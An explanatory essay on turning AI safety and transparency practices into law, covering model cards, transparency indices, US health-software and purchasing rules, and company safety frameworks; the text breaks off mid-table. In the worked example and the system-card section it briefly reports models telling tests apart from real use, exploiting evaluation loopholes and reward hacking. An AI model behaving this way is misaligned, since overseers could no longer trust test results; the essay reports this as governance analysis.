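# Writing AI Safety and Transparency Standards into Norms and Law

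## How a technical practice becomes a legal duty

AI safety and transparency standards are written expectations for how companies that build AI test their systems, limit the dangers and report what they find. Most of them started as industry practices. When a developer releases a new model (the trained program underneath a chatbot or coding tool), it usually publishes a model card, a short document on the model's uses, test results and limits. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies on severe risks that define which abilities would count as dangerous and which tests and safeguards each would trigger.

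The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Governments in the United States, Europe and China are now trying to do this. The work is difficult because a document that engineers wrote for other engineers often lacks what an inspector or a judge needs.

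### Norms, standards, codes and statutes

A disclosure norm is an expectation shared among developers. If everyone in the field publishes test results, a company that doesn't looks odd, but it breaks no law. A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or document something. Engineers usually draft it through a standards body, and following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A code of practice, drafted by industry and others, is closer to law because a company may sign it to show how it meets an existing legal duty. A statute is an act of a legislature and binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it.

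Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, says a usable AI standard has to contain performance requirements, disclosure about training data, methods of validation, protection against attacks, and a statement of how much risk is acceptable. Yoo would leave most of this to voluntary standards, because technical experts write them, users can choose among them, and nobody has to amend a statute when the technology changes. Yoo also expects some pressure from the market, since a company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know that the model is reliable. That argument seems right for buyers but weaker for people who never bought anything, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to carry out. Yoo concedes that voluntary standards can lead to a race to the bottom or fall under the industry's control, but replies that government rules have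 the same weaknesses.

Standards also differ in what they require. A safety standard sets out what a developer must do or achieve, while a transparency standard sets out what it must disclose and to whom. For a pressure cooker, a safety standard might require the lid to hold at a given pressure, and a transparency standard might require the maximum pressure to be printed on the base.

A legal duty to "disclose" is incomplete unless it says who must receive the information, because recipients have different uses for it. The public can compare products and complain. A regulator can receive details of a company's defences that would help attackers if published. Business customers want to know how the model will behave in their own line of work. An auditor (an outsider who checks statements and practices against a stated criterion) needs records and access to the system.

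### Six routes into law

A technical practice can acquire legal force in at least six ways.

1. A legislature copies the practice into a statute. Carmakers offered seat belts for years before governments made them compulsory.
2. A statute makes a firm publish its own document and then follow it. Some privacy laws work like this: a website writes its own privacy policy, must post it, and breaks the law if it does something else with visitors' data.
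3. A law cites a technical standard. When a city adopts an electrical code that a private association drew up, an inspector can fail a house for departing from an engineers' wiring manual.
4. Firms sign a code, and the signature counts as evidence that they comply with a broader law. A cloud-storage company in the EU can join an approved data-protection code and point to it when a regulator asks how it looks after customers' files.
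5. A large buyer makes the practice a condition of purchase. If a school district buys lunches only from kitchens with a food-safety certificate, every caterer that wants the contract needs one.
6. Courts and regulators apply general law against deception and harm. A shop that sells a leaking coat as waterproof is in trouble without any statute on coats.

The routes differ mainly in who controls the content. A legislature that copies a practice into law fixes the text and has to act again to change it. Under a publish-and-follow statute, the firm writes the content, so it may be able to weaken its own obligations. A law that cites a standard leaves the content to a standards body. A purchasing condition applies only to firms that want to sell to the buyer. General law offers little detail in advance, since a court decides afterwards what the firm should have done.

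Governments combine these routes. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. Following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume compliance unless they can show otherwise. For general-purpose models, the Act relies on a code of practice.

### Precise rules and open-ended requirements

Whoever turns a technical practice into a legal duty has to decide how exact the wording should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice with traffic law. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Drivers know in advance what it permits, and a camera can enforce it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, an open-ended requirement that somebody must apply case by case. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, a rule might require developers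 to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, using a named protocol. A principle might say only that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

A precise rule goes out of date when the technology changes. It starts to cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones, and until somebody amends it, firms have a reason to do only what its wording requires. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that detected an official emissions test and cut exhaust fumes only during the test.

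An open-ended requirement stays useful longer than a fixed rule, because what counts as "reasonable" or "safe" can change with the state of the art. But it is harder to follow and enforce. Firms cannot be sure what will satisfy the regulator, so cautious firms do more than they need to and bold ones do too little. The regulator has to argue each case on its facts, which takes more money and expertise than enforcing a fixed rule.

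The paper recommends starting with open-ended duties for frontier AI, having regulators and outsiders watch closely how developers interpret them, and turning them into specific rules as good practice becomes clear. Some requirements could be rules from the start. The paper states openly that this approach assumes that safety practices are still immature, that developers' incentives depart from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write a detailed rule for it. The approach depends heavily on the last assumption. Open-ended duties rely most on a regulator's judgement in the early years, when the regulator has had the least time to develop it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for governments to build that capacity urgently.

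### Can anyone carry the rule out?

A duty may also require something that nobody can do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four popular proposals for the United States: disclosure to the public, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. It assesses whether each is technically feasible (engineers have an agreed method for doing what the rule demands) and institutionally feasible (a public body has the capacity to run it), and finds problems of both kinds with all four.

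Engineers cannot reliably produce some of the disclosures that lawmakers like to request, such as a forecast of a system's effects or an explanation of why a model gave one particular answer. This limits disclosure as a regulatory tool, although it looks like the least expensive one because the firm gathers the information and the regulator only has to name what it wants. Guha and colleagues draw on research into older disclosure laws to argue that disclosure works best when readers can understand it and act on it, and when someone can verify it. Food labels, which are often compared to AI documents, do badly on verification. US agencies gave up random sampling of food products decades ago, and in 1994 the federal audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Government has also struggled with its own disclosures. A 2020 executive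 order told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but at best half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and the border agency at first left out its face-scanning system.

A registration requirement must specify which models it covers, but researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. A model can also gain abilities after registration, through further training or added software tools. Someone must then follow up on missing filings. Sponsors of US clinical trials, for example, must post their results in a federal database, but almost 55% of trials in one sample were in violation, and officials still avoided imposing the daily fines available to them.

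With licensing, the regulator must set a pass mark before a model is released. A crash test can imitate the collisions that cars have, but a general model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models constantly, so the regulator has to decide which updates require a new review of the licence.

Audits need common criteria and independent auditors. New York City required bias audits of hiring software, then twice delayed enforcement amid many comments and questions about what the audits involved. HireVue, which sells such software, publicised an audit that outsiders could read only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. In randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when paid from government funds than when paid by the inspected company.

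Much of this evidence comes from food, medicine and pollution, where regulators face thousands of firms. Rules for frontier models apply to perhaps one or two dozen, so volume should be less of an obstacle. The shortage of expertise is harder to dismiss, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. Guha and colleagues therefore recommend modest first steps, including reporting of harmful events and public oversight of private auditors, and advise against a new super-agency. They add that the four categories overlap. For example, if a government must review an audit before a model goes on sale, the audit works as a licence.

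### Computing power as a poor proxy

A feasible rule can still regulate the wrong thing. Lawmakers often care about a quality they cannot measure in advance, so they write a measurable proxy into the law. A minimum age for buying alcohol, for example, is a proxy for maturity. When the proxy is only loosely related to the quality lawmakers care about, the rule applies to the wrong cases.

The best-known proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26.

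The reason for choosing compute is that developers can estimate it before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but that governments often learn of these only after training, or even after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that data centre operators may be able to confirm the figure.

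The same report explains why compute predicts danger poorly. Models for text, images and other kinds of data use vastly different amounts of it, and it doesn't measure how widely people use a model or for what. The link also weakens over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and developers can get comparable models with much less of it by reusing existing ones. If, purely for illustration, the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24 four years later. A model with that ability would then fall below both the Californian and European thresholds while being no less dangerous.

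Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds also ignore the computing power a model consumes when people use it. A model can become more capable if its operator lets it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best, without any change in the computing power used to train it.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari takes the milder view that a threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but is insufficient as a whole system of control. The milder view fits the evidence better, since no rival measure is available before training starts. But it holds only if those models are then examined and somebody has the power to change the threshold.

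### Four questions for any rule

These difficulties arise at different stages of a legal duty, and they suggest four questions to ask about any rule on AI safety or disclosure.

- Specification: does the rule say what the developer must disclose, clearly enough that two competent readers would agree on whether a given document satisfies it?
- Checking: can anyone outside the developer find out whether the document is true, with the access and the skill to do so?
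- Revision: what happens when the developer rewrites the document, updates the model, or the technology moves on?
- Consequence: what follows from a breach, and is it serious enough to change a developer's behaviour?

The answers conflict with one another. A tightly specified duty is easier to check but harder to revise. A large fine does little if nobody can detect the breach, and the clinical-trial database suggests that even an easily visible breach may bring no fine.

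### A worked example: "publish the results of safety tests"

If a statute requires developers to publish the results of their safety tests, a developer could comply by posting one true sentence from which readers would learn almost nothing: "Our model passed 98 per cent of our safety tests, and we consider it safe to release."

| Words in the statement | What the reader cannot tell | Wording that would close the gap |
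|---|---|---|
| "Our model" | Whether the tests used the version on sale, and with which safeguards | Test the released version, with safeguards on and off; repeat after any change that could materially alter the results |
| "passed" | What counted as a pass, and who chose the mark | State the pass mark, the date of setting it, and how the previous model scored |
| "98 per cent" | What went wrong in the other 2 per cent | Report every test separately, with the number of attempts and a description of each serious failure |
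| "our safety tests" | Which dangers the tests covered, and whether the developer dropped some | List all tests begun, by type of danger, including abandoned ones |
| "we consider it safe" | Whether anyone else would agree | Keep the records, and let a regulator or independent auditor repeat a sample of the tests |

The percentage is the most misleading part because it doesn't show how serious the failures are. If the developer ran 500 tests, the model failed ten, and all ten might concern help with a biological weapon. Even a tiny failure rate can matter at scale. Yoo notes that a system with 99.999% accuracy errs about once in a hundred thousand uses, so a service that answers a hundred million requests a day would make around a thousand daily errors.

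The statement also omits how hard the testers tried. A model that fails to break into a computer network in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours with better tools, so the duty should cover the time, tools and computing power that the testers allowed. Yoo makes the general point that passing one kind of test is different from passing another, citing an engineering standard for automated driving that separates seven forms of validation, including simulation, closed-course trials and public-road trials.

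Another clause would require the developer to publish by the day of release and keep earlier versions available. A further clause would set a penalty for omissions and false statements.

The longer wording has drawbacks. Named tests become outdated as models improve, so a drafter would do better to put them in an annex that the regulator can revise, and to keep in the statute an open-ended duty to report enough for a competent outsider to judge the danger. Full test results on weapons could help attackers, which is a reason to send those to the regulator and a summary to the public. Requiring new tests for every small update would delay fixes for users. The word "materially" is meant to prevent this, though it will lead to disputes over what it means.

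One gap remains however carefully the duty is drafted. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore comply fully with the tightened duty, in good faith, and publish accurate results that describe only how the model behaves during testing.

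## Model cards: a voluntary practice and its use in US health and purchasing rules

Model cards are among the oldest of these documents, and they began with a narrower problem than catastrophic risk. In the 2010s, researchers repeatedly found that commercial face-analysis software failed far more often on some people than on others. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. These faults became known only after companies had put the software into use. Models came with little or no information about which people they worked well for.

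*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a standard record of one or two pages. The paper borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets on how a component performs under different test conditions. It also cited medicine, where the US drug regulator has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

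### The nine sections of the original card

The proposal included a worked example, a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer fills in | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses to avoid | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotion |
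| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect results, and which of these the developer tested | Tested age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may matter too, but no public data existed |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-off points, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and the reason for choosing them | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
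| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates for younger and older men and women |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, safeguards, troubling uses | Photographs show public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups | No data on race or skin type; only two genders |

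Much of this is ordinary product information. The unusual demand is that developers report errors separately for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 2% of 900 photographs of young people and on 20% of 100 photographs of old people. Its overall error rate is only 3.8%, because just a tenth of the photographs show old people.

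When the smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it labelled people in other groups as smiling. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out happy moments from a photo album, but perhaps not one with diverse users.

Their second example was a model that scores online comments for toxicity, built by Jigsaw, a Google unit. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". After Jigsaw worked on the problem, version 5 treated these terms much more evenly. A card for version 1 would therefore mislead anyone using version 5, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with each release.

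The template is loose by legal standards. Developers may adapt the sections, withhold proprietary techniques and leave out most details of the training data if those are confidential. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail).

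### From model cards to system cards

A chatbot combines a model with filters, hidden instructions, connections to other software and a user interface. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the common comparison of the model to a car's engine, which can't go anywhere without wheels and steering. A document about the whole product is usually called a system card.

Companies use the name "system card" for different things. Meta has published 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users, for example, how Facebook and Instagram rank what they show. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for technical reports on safety tests, which they release with new models. Microsoft publishes similar material as "Transparency Notes", while Google mostly keeps the name "model card".

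The system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, shows how far the document has moved from the 2018 template. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five leading models and judged Anthropic's to be the most detailed about the system as a whole. It covers:

- agentic risks, meaning what could go wrong when the model carries out tasks on its own
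- tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks
- reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring of a task instead of doing the task
- work on alignment, or whether the model's behaviour matches what its developer intended
- interpretability studies, which examine the computations inside the model
- welfare assessments, which consider whether the model could have interests of its own
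- evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework

By the same account, OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released the month before, has the most extensive safety tests of the five. It includes tests by several outside organisations that tried to make the model misbehave.

Hardly any of these headings appear in the original proposal. The central subject has changed from unequal errors between groups of people to severe misuse and loss of control. Mamirov and colleagues designed a scoring scheme for today's cards, weighted by what they consider important for safety, and allotted 3 of its 100 points to tests of fairness and bias.

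An advantage of a voluntary norm is that developers can change what they report. They could add sections on reward hacking to their model cards without waiting for legislators to amend a law, but they can also leave sections out.

### What 32,111 cards contain

Developers of all sizes share models on the website Hugging Face, and most models don't come from a large company with a safety team. The site encourages uploaders to write cards and offers a template. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

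The researchers then searched the cards for keywords that indicate each standard section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In model cards, developers usually described how they made the model but left out how well it worked and where it failed. Cards for popular models were better, but most still had no section on limitations. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the share with a section on limitations or evaluation fell.

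Keyword searches detect only whether a section exists, and the results look even worse on a closer reading of the text. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score for a whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to replace. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not meant for production use. Such disclaimers may protect the developer but give users little information about when the model fails.

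The environmental sections are an exception. Few cards had one, but software had apparently written about 85% of those, because some model-building tools record carbon emissions and insert the figure automatically. So developers will publish a fact when doing so takes no effort, but an honest account of a model's weaknesses is harder to automate.

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards bring in more users by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared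 with 2.4% for the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch. That is possible, but one positive result out of two is weak evidence that the market rewards documentation. Any such reward has not been enough to get most developers to spend the 40 minutes.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large companies that develop foundation models (general models that others build products on) on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses the computing power used in the final training run and whether it reports how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, since overlap inflates a model's test scores.

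The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's own properties and risks, and its distribution and use. For each indicator, the researchers define what counts as sufficient disclosure, and companies can respond to their scores before publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

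| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers gathered public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method make it uncertain whether the averages show real progress followed by a real collapse. In 2024 the researchers let companies include previously unpublished information in their reports, and each company did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this information was substantial, such as the computing power used for training, but some only confirmed that a company had not employed people to create training data.

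In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, they made several stricter so that a vague disclosure would no longer earn a point. A company could therefore score lower even if its disclosures had not changed. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years. Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

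Still, stricter marking doesn't explain the whole 17-point fall. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% submitted a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The size of the fall is a poor measure of how much companies changed, but many of them seem to have become less open.

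Scores varied widely between companies, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which supports Yoo's expectation of pressure from business customers. The middling scores of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta show the limits of that pressure. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

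IBM's result weakens the argument that the indicators are impossible to meet, although a company whose main business isn't competing to build the most capable model may have fewer secrets to protect. One indicator covers the overlap between a model's training data and its tests. No company disclosed this adequately, so readers of every card have to take the test scores partly on trust.

Signatories of the EU's code of practice, which has its own Model Documentation Form, scored slightly higher than other companies. California law now requires some transparency reports. Both measures are too recent for the 2025 scores to show much about their effect.

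### Two scorecards, opposite verdicts on xAI

Mamirov and colleagues tried to score model documentation without the companies' help. Their first obstacle was inconsistent labelling, with 947 different section names across the documents of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, and even licence terms appeared under eight. A regulator comparing a thousand cards by computer would struggle to find the same fact in each.

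An automated pipeline searches the public web for documents about a model for each topic on a list. Three language models then independently label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The documentation lost the most points for its coverage of deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety.

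By this measure xAI was among the most transparent companies, at about 80%, but in the same month the Transparency Index ranked it joint last, with 14 out of 100. The two projects measure different things. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 includes a lot about how the model refuses dangerous requests. The Index also covers data sources, the cost of training, users and effects on society, areas where xAI disclosed little.

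A law that requires a developer to "be transparent" would lead to the same disagreement, because a company could cite one respected score and its critics could cite the other. A legislature therefore has to list the facts it wants. The first US rule to do this for AI concerned hospital software.

### HTI-1: the card as a certification rule

American hospitals keep patient records in software that the federal government certifies. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the criteria. Certification is officially voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so vendors effectively need it. HHS (2023) reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products.

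These record systems increasingly include predictive tools. A tool might warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate who is likely to return to hospital after discharge. In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which added transparency about such tools to its certification criteria (ONC, 2024). HHS wanted doctors and nurses to have a consistent set of facts for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

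The card became a list of 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives their content in plain words:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

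The questions closely resemble the 2018 template, with two sensible additions. The question about funding could reveal a conflict of interest, and the one about maintenance is useful because a tool can get worse as patients and treatments change. Vendors also had to apply risk management to their tools.

Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty fell on the company that sold the certified software, and only for tools it supplied as part of that software. This put responsibility on a firm that ONC already supervised, but a hospital that wrote its own algorithm or bought one separately got no card under the rule. Only the software's users received the attributes. Patients had no right to see them, even if a sepsis alert had failed to sound in their own case.

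HTI-1 specified what to disclose far better than the voluntary norm had. Two inspectors could work down its list and agree on which items were missing, though the regulation allowed software to show some of the harder items, including external validation, as not available. Whether the disclosures were accurate was harder to check. An inspector could see that the software displayed an accuracy figure, but would need patient data and a good deal of time to find out whether it was right.

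### HTI-5: removal after two years

In December 2025, less than a year after the compliance date, ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement as part of HTI-5, a broad proposal to deregulate health software. In its summary of the plan, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the agency said it would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, revise seven more, and "fully remove" what it now called the AI "model card" requirements. It described the listed criteria as already well established in the market, duplicated by other rules, or obstacles to innovation.

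On the AI cards, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC gave more specific reasons, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

The argument about utility is serious. Guha and colleagues' doubts about disclosures that readers can't act on apply here, since a nurse responding to an alarm won't read 31 attributes first. But the more likely reader is the committee that decides which tools a hospital switches on, and a benefit there wouldn't show up at the bedside. A lack of demonstrated benefit after one year also doesn't show that there was none. ONC could have studied how hospitals used the cards before deciding.

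Opponents also objected that little else existed. The requirements were narrow, but Mondaq's legal commentary *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* counted them among the only federal transparency guardrails for AI in healthcare.

ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back from the original plan, and the number of criteria to be removed fell from 34 to 14. The final rule still eliminates the AI cards, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports, and it also drops the risk management duty. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the entire rule, not from eliminating the cards alone.

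The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of the agency's changes but did not single out the cards. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), and a few amendments follow on 1 January 2027. The card requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December 2026. It will end in a few weeks, after applying for about two years.

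Vendors may keep publishing the attributes, since they have already collected them. A hospital can also refuse to buy a tool without them, similar to what the federal government has begun to do in its own purchasing.

### Federal purchasing: the card as a contract term

In December 2025, the same month that ONC proposed to drop model cards from medical software, the White House budget office told federal agencies to start asking for them when buying large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. Its memorandum, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

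Documents are the main evidence that an agency gets. At a minimum, it should obtain four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the model
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for the people who will use the product
- a way for those users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more information when it needs to, such as the vendor's training methods, its tests for political bias, or the hidden instructions that steer the model's answers. The memorandum discourages agencies from demanding especially sensitive material such as model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

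Under the executive order, contracts must let the agency charge the vendor the cost of removing the system if the agency ends the contract over a breach that the vendor failed to fix within a reasonable time. A company that lies to the government about something that matters to payment can also face a suit under the False Claims Act, a general law that allows triple damages.

Unlike a public duty, a contract term of this kind binds only companies that sell to the government, and only the agency can enforce it. An agency that depends on a product may prefer to overlook a model card with little detail. The vendor owes the card to the agency, so the public may never see it, and two agencies can accept different levels of detail from the same vendor. But an agency can ask better questions the next year without a new statute, and it can withhold payment without first winning a court case.

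Purchasing conditions also depend on whether a buyer can verify the answers. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines this using two older checklists for public buyers, from the World Economic Forum and the Canadian government. Canada's directive requires departments to test training data for unintended biases. Experts can do part of this by checking whether the data's labellers agreed with one another and, if the data record group membership, whether some groups are missing.

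The quality of training data is much harder to assess when the buyer sees only the finished model, as is normal with a commercial language model. Experts have no reliable way to predict what harm a measured flaw in the data will cause. The Canadian checklist also calls for a "meaningful explanation" of decisions, but an explanation that is meaningful for a refused loan may be useless for a medical error.

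These difficulties are greater for ideological neutrality, because people disagree about it far more than about the quality of a dataset. A card can report how a model scored on a particular test of political bias, but the agency still has to decide whether that test measures neutrality. The article on checklists assumes that buyers have enough qualified experts to make such judgements. Few new AI PhDs enter public service, so many agencies probably don't have enough.

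A common format would at least make vendors' answers comparable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, began work on one in 2025. In a pilot project, it writes early texts called "zero drafts" and passes them to private standards bodies to develop. One of the project's topics is the documentation of datasets and models. Purchasing offices could include the resulting voluntary standard in their contracts instead of each writing its own list.

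### What the card gained and lost

Under the voluntary norm, developers could expand the model card from two pages on unequal error rates into a long report on cyberattacks and deception, and anyone could read it. They could also leave the awkward sections empty without penalty, and most developers on Hugging Face did.

Certification exposed the blanks in model cards and gave vendors a strong commercial reason to fill them. But it also reduced the card to a fixed list for a limited class of tools, available to the software's users rather than to everyone. The card became easier to abolish too, because a rule, unlike a norm, can be repealed. A new administration took only about ten months to go from a proposal to a final rule against the cards.

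When a purchasing contract requires a model card, the card has a reader with money at stake, which neither the voluntary norm nor the health certification rule could guarantee. But the government may be the only reader, and it will look for what matters to it as a customer. An agency checking for political neutrality, for example, has no particular reason to examine the section on biological weapons.

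None of the three arrangements requires anyone outside the company to repeat the developer's tests. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about the integrity of the card's creator therefore applies to the certified and contractual versions almost as much as to the original.

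## Company safety frameworks and how they change between versions

A safety framework mostly concerns models that the developer has yet to build, unlike a model card, which describes an existing one. It therefore consists largely of promises about what the company will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

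### The parts of a framework

A complete promise specifies a dangerous ability (the capability threshold), a test for it, and the required safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or stronger defences against theft of the model. It also sets out what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready, such as delaying a release or pausing training.

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". In August 2026 the company thought that Astra, a model in development, might have reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*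 (2026), dated 1 September, that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Two days later it released Astra with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

The framework affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, and its leadership had the final say on whether the new protections were good enough.

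### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. A summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024 spread the practice further. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and promised to publish frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page.

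The deadline for publishing a framework was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four companies with one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates the first frameworks of seven more companies to February 2025, so the deadline seems to have prompted them to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that missed the deadline and had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The commitments were voluntary, so no authority could penalise these six.

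### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't address and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

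| Area | What the criteria cover | Median score | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|---|
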